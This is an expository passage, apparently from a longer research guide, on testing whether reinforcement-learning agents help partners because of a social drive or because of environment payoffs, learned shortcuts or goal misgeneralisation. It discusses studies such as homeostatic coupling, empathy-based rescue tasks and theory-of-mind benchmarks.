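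When each agent's episode ends separately, an agent may also spend much of its training alone, with no partner to practise helping. Bringing the partner back after a delay, as Baker's Oasis world does, gives the agent more practice but makes death less harmful, so preventing it brings less benefit.

### Setting a cost and checking the selfish optimum

Removing every payoff for helping makes a selfish agent indifferent to it, and an indifferent agent may still help by chance or out of habit. Helping must therefore also require the agent to give up something that would have benefited it. A full agent next to an endless supply of food loses nothing by giving away a meal.

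Time spent helping is a sacrifice only if the agent has something else to do. If a detour of k steps delays a reward of R points, the agent loses R(1 − γᵏ), where γ is the discount factor. For a reward of 10 points, a ten-step detour and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.96 points. The designer can also subtract a fixed number of points for every step.

Because much everyday kindness costs very little, the designer should start with a low cost and raise it in steps, as described earlier.

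The last step is to calculate whether a selfish agent should ever help. In a small world, the designer can do this with value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, until the values stop changing. The designer can then compare helping with the best alternative in every state where helping is possible.

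The size of the difference matters as well as its sign. If a selfish agent would lose only a thousandth of a point by helping, never helping is optimal, but an agent that helps anyway gives up almost nothing. The calculation is exact only if the partner's policy is fixed and the program can list every state, which rules out most complex worlds and most partners that are also learning.

### Homeostatic coupling

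Brown capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. Yoshida and Man built a minimal simulation of this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and added further experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). One agent, the Possessor, has access to food, while the other, the Partner, cannot act and depends on the Possessor.

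Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming Low, and Low energy stays Low until the agent gets food. The Possessor can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor's reward comes from homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state. A number D, called the drive, measures how far the agent is from its preferred state, and the reward is the amount by which D falls:

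r = β(D_now − D_next)

β is a scaling constant. In this world, D is 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. If β is 1, the agent earns 2.94 points for going from Low to High and loses the same amount for going back.

A selfish Possessor should always choose EAT, because eating restores its energy when Low and maintains it when High. PASS leaves a Low Possessor hungry and exposes a High one to the 10 per cent risk of becoming Low. Yoshida and Man argue this from a diagram of all the transitions between states, so before training any agents they had already carried out the last design step.

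They then varied separately what the Possessor could see and what its reward depended on:

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes, at half weight |
| Full | Yes | Yes, at half weight |

In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's total drive is

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

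In homeostatic coupling, an agent's bodily drive depends partly on its partner's bodily state. The coupling weight of 0.5 has the same role as λ. The cognitive condition is a useful control because the agent has all the information it needs to help but gets no reward for helping.

Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each condition. In the "none" condition, agents rarely passed food, and in both the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, episodes stayed short. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, Possessors kept both agents alive for long periods. Those in the "affective" condition could not see when the Partner needed food, so they passed it often, whether or not the Partner needed it. When the Partner's energy was Low, Possessors in the "full" condition passed food more often than those in the "affective" condition.

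The same pattern appeared in a row of five squares with food at one end and the Partner at the other. To feed the Partner, the Possessor had to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy was now a number between −1 and 1, with an ideal value of 0, and the drive was its square, so too much food was also bad. With β = 100, a coupled Possessor gains 4.5 points from a meal that raises the Partner's energy from −0.5 to −0.4, but loses 1.5 points from a meal that raises it from 0.1 to 0.2.

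### Learning to read the partner's condition

In these experiments, the program gave the Possessor the Partner's energy as a labelled number. Yoshida and Man's 2025 paper goes further by having the Possessor infer that energy from the Partner's outward expression. A fixed random neural network turns each agent's energy into five visible numbers, rather like a facial expression. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to recover energy from expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression.

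This partly answers Byrnes's question of how an inborn circuit could respond to another's feelings. The agent gets a labelled signal only for its own body and learns the rest. But this works only because both agents produce expressions with exactly the same network, and because the program identifies the Partner's five numbers for the Possessor.

Yoshida and Man measured how many steps both agents survived on the row of squares, again with 20 runs per condition. The ± values are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

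| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

In the cognitive and full rows, the Possessor received the raw expression. When it received the decoded energy instead, survival with a trained decoder averaged 342 steps in the cognitive condition and 2,812 in the full condition.

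The cognitive result is about what we would expect if the Partner got no food. Each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, so a Partner that starts at 0 and never eats reaches −1 after 333 steps. The difference between the cognitive and coupled conditions is therefore very clear, but the difference between affective and full is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap.

Possessors that relied on an untrained decoder in the affective condition kept the Partner alive for 1,628 steps on average, although such a decoder doesn't measure the Partner's energy. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and leave the explanation to further experiments. They suggest that it may have to do with energy being a continuous number, since it did not happen in the simpler world.

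We suspect chance played a large part. Even a random decoder usually gives different outputs for a hungry Partner and a fed one. The Possessor is rewarded for feeding the Partner if the output happens to be closer to zero when the Partner is fed, and for letting it starve if the output is further from zero. Some runs would therefore go very well and others badly. The wide confidence interval fits this explanation, because it implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average. Plotting the 20 runs separately would show whether they fall into two groups.

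A long-lived Partner does not prove that the Possessor's drive tracks the Partner's welfare. Some of these Possessors kept their Partners alive with a drive that responded to an arbitrary function of the Partner's expression.

### What helping costs the Possessor

Yoshida and Man showed that a selfish Possessor should never pass food, but not how much it would lose by doing so. The calculations that follow are ours. Adding up all future rewards gives a return of

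G = β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)],

where D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1 − γ is 0.01, so each step spent Low instead of High lowers the return by only 0.01 × 2.94, or about 0.03 points. The agent loses 2.94 points when its energy falls, but gets nearly all of them back when it eats, much as in the earlier example of a drive that cancels itself out.

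If the Possessor passes food while its own energy is High, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming Low, and it can eat at the next step. The expected cost is

0.1 × 2.94 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003 points.

This assumes that β is 1, since the paper gives a value of 100 for the larger worlds but none for this one. A different β would multiply the losses and gains from helping by the same factor.

With a coupling weight of 0.5, passing food to a Low Partner brings 1.47 points at once. The Partner's energy falls again after ten steps on average, for a discounted loss of about 1.34 points. The net gain is 0.135, about 46 times what the Possessor loses by passing the food. A Possessor that could see its Partner's energy should therefore pass food even at a coupling weight of about 0.011. The experiment shows that the drive works when helping takes almost nothing from the helper, but not that agents would help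 at a substantial loss to themselves.

Selfish agents learned not to pass food even though they lose little by doing so, possibly because their early value estimates don't reflect how soon they can recover by eating. Until those estimates improve, an agent that passes food from the High state appears to lose the full 0.1 × 2.94, or 0.29 points.

On the row of squares, the Possessor can help the Partner without missing a meal. A meal provides 0.1 units of energy, enough for 33 steps. After eating, the Possessor can pick up more food, walk four squares to the Partner, hand it over and walk back in ten steps, well before it needs to eat again. An ideal selfish agent would be indifferent to the trip, so the simpler world's argument for always choosing EAT doesn't apply here. To make the Possessor miss meals by helping, the designer could reduce the food supply or lengthen the row until the Possessor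 can't keep both agents fully fed.

Ending the episode when either agent starves is a less serious flaw than it appears, because the reward depends only on changes in the drive. After the episode ends, the agent gets no more reward, just as if its drive had stopped changing. In the simplest world, a Possessor that has just eaten is already at its lowest possible drive, so it loses nothing when the Partner's death ends the episode.

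This would change if the Possessor also received a small survival bonus of 0.001 points per step. By passing food every ninth step, it could keep the Partner from being Low for ten steps in a row, even without seeing the Partner's energy. Every nine steps, it would gain 0.009 points and lose about 0.003. A selfish agent would therefore keep its Partner alive, and the none condition would no longer be a baseline without payoffs.

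### A partner that could return the favour

In Yoshida and Man's third world, both agents move freely in two dimensions. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and needs food from its partner. Each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that reduces its energy to −0.7. A selfish agent might therefore rescue its partner now so that the partner can rescue it later, which would break the rule that the recipient must be unable to repay.

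However, accidents happen only while both agents can move. While its partner is immobile, an agent is safe and can keep eating until the partner starves about 300 steps later. Rescuing the partner puts the helper at risk again. At γ = 0.99, the discounted chance of an accident is about 5 per cent, and an agent that had an accident at the ideal energy level would immediately lose 49 points, some of which it could regain after a rescue. By this estimate, a selfish agent does better by not rescuing its partner. Consistent with this, agents in the none and cognitive conditions did not learn to help.

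If accidents could also happen to an agent whose partner was immobile, rescuing the partner would benefit the rescuer, which might later need rescuing itself. One line of code determines whether the environment rewards or punishes a rescue, and a designer could easily change that line without realising its effect. The two agents also shared network weights, which makes it harder to treat them as independent learners.

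### Whether the result follows by definition

Once the Partner's hunger is part of the Possessor's own drive, feeding the Partner is another way for the Possessor to earn reward. Anyone who knew the reward function could have predicted that a good learner would help. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) notes that minimal prosocial behaviour is hard to interpret when agents may help because of an explicit social reward, a built-in bonus or direct access to another agent's internal state.

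This objection is right about the best policy, but a learner does not always find that policy. On changing boards, Pihlakas's agents seem not to have learned to act on their reward for each other's meals, whereas Yoshida and Man's agents learned to fetch food, carry it and hand it over. The cognitive condition also shows that seeing another's need is not enough to make an agent help. Without this control, a reader could suspect that the Possessor in the full condition helped only because it had more information.

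In their 2024 paper, Yoshida and Man suggest that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis for prosocial behaviour to emerge. The experiment supports this only for worlds where helping brings the helper nothing. The wolves that waited for a companion and the agents that learned to return favours had no such motivation.

The result would be less predictable if the designer left more for the agent to learn. The decoder does this to some extent, because whether the Possessor helps then depends on how well it has learned to infer its Partner's state. Making the agent sacrifice more to help would also be useful, since it would show how much the agent gives up for the Partner and whether this matches the weight of 0.5 in the program.

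### Rescues that cost the helper something

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a series of rescue tasks in which what the helper loses is easier to see. The earliest, from *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022), is based on the experiment with trapped rats. One agent explores a danger zone, where it can be injured, and turns red if it is. The other is in a safe zone with a switch that opens a passage between the zones. The injured agent can't reach the switch, and it recovers once it enters the safe zone.

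Before the rescue, the helper had been injured. A network of simulated neurons learned to connect the helper's own pain with the colour red, so that seeing a red companion later activated the same pain neurons. Relief from this shared pain was the reward for pressing the switch. The helper learned to go straight to the switch, but it had no task of its own, so it gave up nothing by helping.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave the helper its own goal, which earns it 10 points. It loses 1 point per step, including the extra steps a rescue takes. The companion moves at random and never does anything for the helper. The researchers also varied the strength of the drive by inhibiting some of the pain neurons, and recorded how often the helper made the detour.

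After training, helpers with an empathy level of 95 per cent rescued their companion in ten out of ten episodes. At 70 per cent they did so in five to nine, at 45 per cent in three to six, and at 10 per cent in none. Helpers with high empathy made the trip at any distance, while those at intermediate levels helped much less often when the trip was long. This combines a dose-response test with a cost sweep, and both show the pattern we would expect from a social drive. Agents began to help when the reward from relief exceeded 47.3 per cent of the combined reward from relief and their own task. If the task reward is 10 points, the relief had to be worth about 9.

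The pain neurons supply both the reward for helping and the helper's information about its companion's distress, so the baseline, which sets empathy to zero, removes both. The comparison therefore can't show whether the helper ignores its companion because it has no motive or because it can't detect the distress. Yoshida and Man's cognitive condition avoids this problem. A better control here would let the helper see the distress but remove the reward for relieving it.

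Zhao and colleagues also tested a companion that sometimes turned red without being injured. Over ten trials, a helper with 95 per cent empathy made 124 useful rescues and 63 unnecessary ones, and reached its own goal only four times. When the researchers had it also check the companion's surroundings for danger, the unnecessary rescues stopped and it reached its goal in all ten trials. They acknowledge that the deception was easy to detect. The original helper's social drive responded to the companion's colour and could be satisfied by changing that colour.

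The same paper includes a snow-clearing game in which a selfish agent should sometimes help. Three agents share a board with ten snowdrifts. When an agent clears a drift, every agent gains 6 points, but the one that cleared it loses 4. That agent still comes out 2 points ahead, though it would gain all 6 if another agent cleared the drift. With no social reward, agents trained with a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), cleared 4.28 drifts on average. Zhao and colleagues' empathic agents cleared about 8.5.

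The paper's own model with empathy set to zero cleared only 0.29, far less than the DQN agents, although neither had a social drive. A researcher who used that model as the selfish baseline would attribute nearly all of the clearing to empathy, while one who used DQN would attribute only about half. Neither comparison isolates the drive perfectly, because DQN is a different learner and the zero-empathy agents missed an available payoff.

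*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a payoff that could be mistaken for kindness. Its gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 points per step. It can smash any vat next to it, and in some layouts a person is trapped inside one.

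When the occupied vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, a DQN agent with no reward for helping "rescued" the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, because smashing the vat was quicker than walking around it. When the vat stood to the side, the same kind of agent never rescued anyone. With an added empathy reward, the rescue rate was at least 99.8 per cent in both layouts. Tong and colleagues needed both layouts to reach the right conclusion about the selfish agent, because the two agents had almost the same rescue rate in the first.

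The penalties in this world were small, however. A ten-step detour lost the agent 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. The result shows that the empathy reward could outweigh a small penalty, but not how large a penalty would stop the agent from helping.

### Rewarding another agent's choices

Tong and colleagues' agent can compute its empathy reward without knowing what the trapped person wants. It learns how useful each position would be for a range of imaginary tasks with random rewards. It has learned from its own experience that anyone inside a vat is stuck, so it assigns a low value to being there. Smashing the vat raises the value of the other person's position, and the agent's reward is the average increase across these tasks.

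Franzmeyer and colleagues had earlier tried a related idea, rewarding a helper for giving a leader more choice. They measured choice in three ways. The simplest counts the positions the leader could reach within n steps. Another uses the entropy of the leader's future positions, which measures how varied they are likely to be. The third measures only immediate choice, which is greater when the leader's next action is harder to predict.

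In one gridworld, the leader had to go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper received nothing for the apple and was rewarded only for how much choice the leader had. It learned to stand on the switch when this reward took account of choices far enough ahead and the helper gave enough weight to later rewards. In another game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Helpers rewarded only for the leader's choice did about as well in this game as helpers rewarded for the leader's success.

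These worlds meet several of the conditions for unrewarded help. The leader's policy is fixed, so it can't learn to return the help, and the helper has almost no reward of its own apart from a small penalty in Tag for leaving the area. But this also means that the helper gives up nothing by helping. The experiments show that a drive based on choice can lead to help, but not whether it would outweigh a competing interest.

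A social drive can also fail to produce help. In one layout, the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, and the leader could reach it without assistance. The helper's reward depended entirely on the leader's situation, but a helper that looked only a short way ahead and gave later rewards considerable weight stood at the entrance and blocked the way. The leader would have had few choices inside the corridor, so the helper received more reward by keeping it out. A researcher who recorded only whether the leader got its apple might have wrongly concluded that the helper had no social drive.

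## Learned shortcuts that look like concern for others

An agent can regularly help its partner without responding to the partner's need, even when the environment gives it nothing in return. If a colour always appears with hunger in training, a rule based on the colour earns as much reward as one based on hunger, so the agent may learn either.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways the intended rule could handle. In one example, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for odour.

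Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures with this arrangement easily but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use position rather than shape. Testing it on more pictures of the original kind would not have revealed this, just as running more episodes on the training board would not reveal which rule a helpful agent follows.

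### A partner that turns red

Suppose a designer rewards an agent whenever its partner's hunger falls. When the partner needs food, it turns from blue to red and moves more slowly, so its hunger is visible. After training, the agent brings the partner food when it is red but not when it is blue. The agent may have learned to feed a hungry partner, or to take food to anything red.

To find out, the designer has to separate the colour from the hunger:

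| What the agent meets | If it responds to hunger | If it responds to red |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry red partner | Brings food | Brings food |
| Fed blue partner | Keeps its food | Keeps its food |
| Red box | Keeps its food | Brings food |
| Hungry blue partner | Brings food | Keeps its food |

Only the red box and the hungry blue partner distinguish the two rules, and the designer should use both. An agent that brings food to both may treat redness and slowness as separate reasons to deliver it, while an agent that brings food to neither may deliver only when it sees both signs together.

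The hungry blue partner is a fair test only because it still moves slowly, which lets the agent perceive its hunger.

An agent that fails these tests may still have a working social drive, because its reward function may still reward it for reducing a partner's hunger even though its learned rule responds to the wrong cue. To check this, the designer can record the agent's first choices with learning switched off, then switch learning on. A box never becomes less hungry, so each delivery to it uses up the agent's food and brings no reward. If the agent gives up on boxes and starts feeding the hungry blue partner, the drive was present and the shortcut was in the learned rule. More practice would not have corrected the earlier rescuer that responded to false alarms, because its reward itself depended on its companion's colour.

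### Pursuing the wrong goal with skill

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, they trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points.

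*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) relates goal misgeneralisation to shortcut learning. The two are similar, but in goal misgeneralisation the shortcut is a reward function, so the agent behaves as if it had been rewarded for something else. An agent that walks a memorised route to its partner's usual square has learned a shortcut policy, while one that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to deliver food to a red box has learned a shortcut goal. The second agent is more likely to fool an observer because it overcomes new obstacles to make the delivery.

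*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose behaviour looks social. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, an expert alongside it visited them in the right order, so following the expert worked well. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it lost points at the wrong spheres and could observe the losses.

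The reward function never included a reward for following, though someone who saw only the test might call the agent loyal because it accepted losses to stay with its companion. This matters for the cost sweep, in which the designer raises the penalty for helping until the agent stops. An agent with a fixed policy may keep helping at any penalty because it learned its rule when the penalty was small. The designer should let the agent continue learning at each new penalty before recording the level at which it stops helping.

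Removing an environment payoff can mislead in the same way. Shah and colleagues also describe a gridworld in which agents earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught them. Agents could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. One group trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training in 100-step episodes was enough to prevent the mistake.

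A selfish agent trained only among predators could keep feeding its partner when the designer removes the predators for a test, and the feeding would then look like the result of a social drive. Training the selfish baseline on the predator-free board from the start avoids this.

### How often training has to separate the cue from the need

Putting some red boxes into the training episodes would give the agent a reason to learn about hunger, but a few boxes may not be enough. Suppose the agent gains 0.6 points from its drive when it feeds a hungry partner and loses 0.5 points for the act of feeding, a net gain of 0.1. In 2 per cent of episodes, the agent meets a red box instead of a hungry partner. An agent that responds to hunger averages 0.098 points per episode. An agent that responds to red also loses 0.5 points on each box, so it averages 0.088. Noise in training can easily hide the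 difference of 0.01.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. They scale returns between 0 and 1 and assume that training stops at a policy with an average return within ε of the best possible. If the levels that distinguish the two goals make up at most a fraction ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level can meet this condition. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

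The amount of randomisation needed varies. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, however, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region during training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. For the agent that responds to red, regret is 0.5 on the box levels and zero on the ordinary ones. A program that selects high-regret levels would keep presenting boxes until the agent stopped feeding them. In their gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly drawn levels, but did not always prevent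 it.

Adding boxes to the training levels also means they can no longer be used as a test, because the agent may learn to ignore boxes and still take food to a red ball. The designer should therefore keep some decoys, and some other signs of hunger, out of training.

### Which cue the agent learns

A designer cannot easily guess which cue an agent will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Colour seemed to matter more to the agent than shape, since it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

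Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this preference by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The agents received each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line through either grid. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents took the line and others took the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sequence of levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of the apparent preference for colour or shape to which grid an agent happened to rely on.

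The choice of decoy therefore matters for the partner that turns red. A yellow or white box is as bright in the red grid as a pure red one, so an agent might bring food to all three. A designer who tested only a blue box would miss the shortcut.

Testing one trained agent is also not enough. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agents heading for a line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80 per cent of trials as a full preference. An agent carrying food will sometimes run into a box by accident too, and testing with an invisible box would show how often.

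Testing an agent on many pairs of objects reveals more about what it values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one object, or first one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and scored every object based on the agent's choices. For about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore consistent, even though they had never had to choose between two objects in training. Consistent choices, however, are weak evidence that an agent has learned the goal its designer intended.

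In these experiments shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after further training on a different goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent that first learns to collect red apples and then meets a partner that turns red may therefore learn little about the partner's hunger. A colour not used earlier in the agent's training would be a safer signal.

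### Value that spills over from self to others

In a second mechanism, the agent confuses its partner's situation with its own, so no misleading colour is needed. Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, thinks empathy comes from this confusion. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) starts from the fact that no animal can experience the reward of every possible situation. The brain therefore learns a reward model, which predicts the reward of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones.

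The reward model works from the brain's internal description of the world, in which "I am eating" and "Joe is eating" have much in common. A model that has learned to predict reward for the first may therefore predict some for the second, so an agent with a purely selfish reward function could value other agents' meals. Millidge argues that to avoid this completely, the brain would need separate concepts for everything that happens to itself and to others, which would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. The theory predicts more empathy towards others who resemble oneself, and Millidge cites studies in which people empathise more with members of their own group and with more closely related species.

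In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) replies that people easily assign different values to similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. A person's own meal and a friend's meal differ even more, since only the first relieves the person's hunger. The brain has to represent this difference to predict what will happen next, and the reward model can use it too. Byrnes accepts that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the baby's brain soon corrects the mistake because the expected reward never arrives.

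Byrnes also gives an example with numbers. An agent values its own next cookie at 10, and because of the overlap it values Joe's at 2. When Joe eats, the agent receives a reward of 0. A standard learner moves its estimate V part of the way towards each result R:

V ← V + α(R − V)

With a learning rate α of 0.1 and no later reward, each cookie Joe eats removes a tenth of the remaining value. After n cookies the value is 2 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.7 after 10 and 0.2 after 22.

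With a social drive or an environment payoff, the value would level off above zero. The table compares the original case with a drive that pays 0.6 when Joe eats, and with a selfish agent that later receives protection from Joe, worth 1.46 after discounting. It assumes that the agent learns from the whole return each time:

| Cookies Joe has eaten | No drive or payoff | Drive only | Payoff only |
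|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.51 |
| 44 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 1.46 |

Early in training, all three agents would sacrifice 0.5 points to give Joe a cookie. The agent with neither a drive nor a payoff stops after 14 cookies. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would stop after 1,386, so in an experiment that ended after 1,000 cookies it would help every time. Early helping can therefore be a temporary error, and a test has to run until the values stop changing. The number of training steps is a poor guide to when that happens, because the agent corrects its estimate only when Joe eats.

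The overlap that Millidge describes can slow the correction. Suppose the learner stores a value of 2 for any cookie that someone eats, and adds 8 if the agent itself is eating. Whenever Joe eats, the shared value falls. The agent's next cookie is then better than expected, so the learner raises both numbers, which restores some of the shared value. If Joe and the agent take turns, the value of Joe's cookie is still about 0.6 after 22 rounds and reaches 0.2 after 50. But it keeps falling towards zero as long as the learner can tell who is eating.

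### What might keep the spillover going

Adults care about other people, so if Byrnes is right about the correction, something must prevent or replace it. Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on Millidge's essay. Millidge answered that much empathy does fade, as people become desensitised to things they see often. Where empathy persists, he suggested, another brain region might identify the other person as a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment. Byrnes asked how that region would work. He instead favours the idea that the brain detects when a feeling comes from imagining someone else's situation, and can then withhold the error signal.

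Researchers who study self-other overlap (representing oneself and others in similar ways) have suggested another answer, that the brain may tolerate the error when only something minor is at stake, such as a friend's cookie. They are unsure of this and have no model of how it would work, but they agree with Byrnes that the brain probably has special mechanisms to protect the overlap.

Millidge and Byrnes are closer than their essays' titles suggest. Millidge relies on a further mechanism to turn the spillover into lasting concern, and Byrnes thinks the overlap between concepts of self and other may be one ingredient of real social instincts. They disagree mainly about how much the overlap can do on its own. For an ordinary simulated learner, the update rule supports Byrnes, because nothing in it preserves a prediction that keeps failing.

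A designer can protect the overlap by training the decoder only on the agent's own energy and expression, as Yoshida and Man did. The partner's meals then never produce an error that could train the decoder to treat the partner differently.

To measure spillover, the designer can train an agent with no social drive on a board with no payoff for helping, and pause learning at regular intervals to record the value the agent gives to a partner about to eat. Millidge proposes a similar use of test stimuli during training. If the value comes from spillover, it should fall as the agent sees more of its partner's meals, and it should start lower for a partner that looks very different from the agent. If a later agent with a social drive keeps a higher value after the first agent's has levelled off, the drive is the likely cause.

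### Apparent mind-reading

Some social drives depend on what another agent knows or believes, so a designer may also want to test whether an agent can infer this, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This ability is different from caring about others. Millidge notes that an agent could simulate someone's thoughts perfectly and feel nothing when it caused them distress.

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) based a gridworld on experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one could not see some of it. The learning agent earned 1,000 points for taking food that a dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for taking food that the dominant agent could see. After 20 million training steps, the best type of agent took the food 93 per cent of the time when it was hidden from the dominant agent,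 and left it alone 99 per cent of the time when it was visible.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Aru, Labash and colleagues point out that an agent could pick safe food using simple geometry. The dominant had a 180-degree field of view, and no walls hid the food. If the dominant faced east, for example, food to its west was safe to take. An agent could learn one such rule for each direction without representing what the dominant saw. Aru and colleagues say only that the task could not rule out this shortcut, not that the agents used it.

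Labash and colleagues could also usually decode from the trained networks whether the dominant saw the food. This does not settle the question, because the geometric rule would produce the same information. They had cautiously called their result "level 0" perspective taking, since the agents had practised the same task for thousands of episodes, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without being trained on them.

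Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts in several other tests. In repeated games, an agent that copies its partner's last move may seem to predict the partner's intentions. In simulated tests of false belief, an agent may be able to predict where another will go from positions and distances alone. The researchers recommend richer, open-ended worlds and closer study of what networks represent. They note that people also sometimes use shortcuts to judge what others think, so using one does not make an agent's behaviour unlike ours.

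Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology: researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its behaviour well enough. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it does not show that the agent used the shortcut. Testing the agent in a new situation can show whether it did. Suppose an agent has learned to lead its partner to food that appears behind the partner's back. The designer then puts the food in front of the partner but behind a wall. An agent that goes by the partner's orientation will do nothing, while one that works out what the partner can see will lead it to the food. The test is fair only if the agent already knows from its own experience that walls block sight. The agent also should not have practised with a partner facing a wall, since it could then have learned another geometric rule.

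### Shortcuts in written tests

The short stories and questions that researchers use to test theory of mind in language models can also contain shortcuts. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, examined eight widely used datasets and found serious shortcuts in four. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for answering the questions, turned the rules into short programs, and counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether features such as the length of an answer predicted which answer was correct.

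The clearest case was Hi-ToM, whose hardest questions ask what one character thinks that a second thinks that a third thinks, and so on. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first character in this chain left the scene. That rule alone scored 95 per cent overall and 99 per cent on the questions with three or four levels of belief. Zhong and colleagues had become suspicious when a model they trained did better on these questions than on the easier ones. In another dataset, ExploreToM, three rules, including naming the last container mentioned, scored 91 per cent.

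Models trained on such data learned little that they could use on other tests. After ordinary training on correct answers, a model with three billion parameters improved from 49.5 to 96.4 per cent on ExploreToM but fell from 38.5 to 32.5 per cent on Hi-ToM. A larger model showed the same pattern. Someone who looked only at ExploreToM would have thought both models had nearly mastered theory of mind.

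To find shortcuts that their rules had missed, Zhong and colleagues changed a few words, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too. On OpenToM, one of the datasets without detected shortcuts, a model trained only on answers fell from 83 to 66 per cent. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering fell from 89 to 81 per cent, and the researchers found that most of its remaining errors came from rewrites that had left the answer unclear. A designer can test helping in the same way, by rewriting a story so that a character no longer wants the help on offer and checking whether the model still gives it.

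### Language models that already know the game

Language models used as agents in a simulation may have been trained on many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and other famous games, including advice about how to play them. A model that cooperates may be repeating an answer from its training data rather than responding to what its choice does for its partner.

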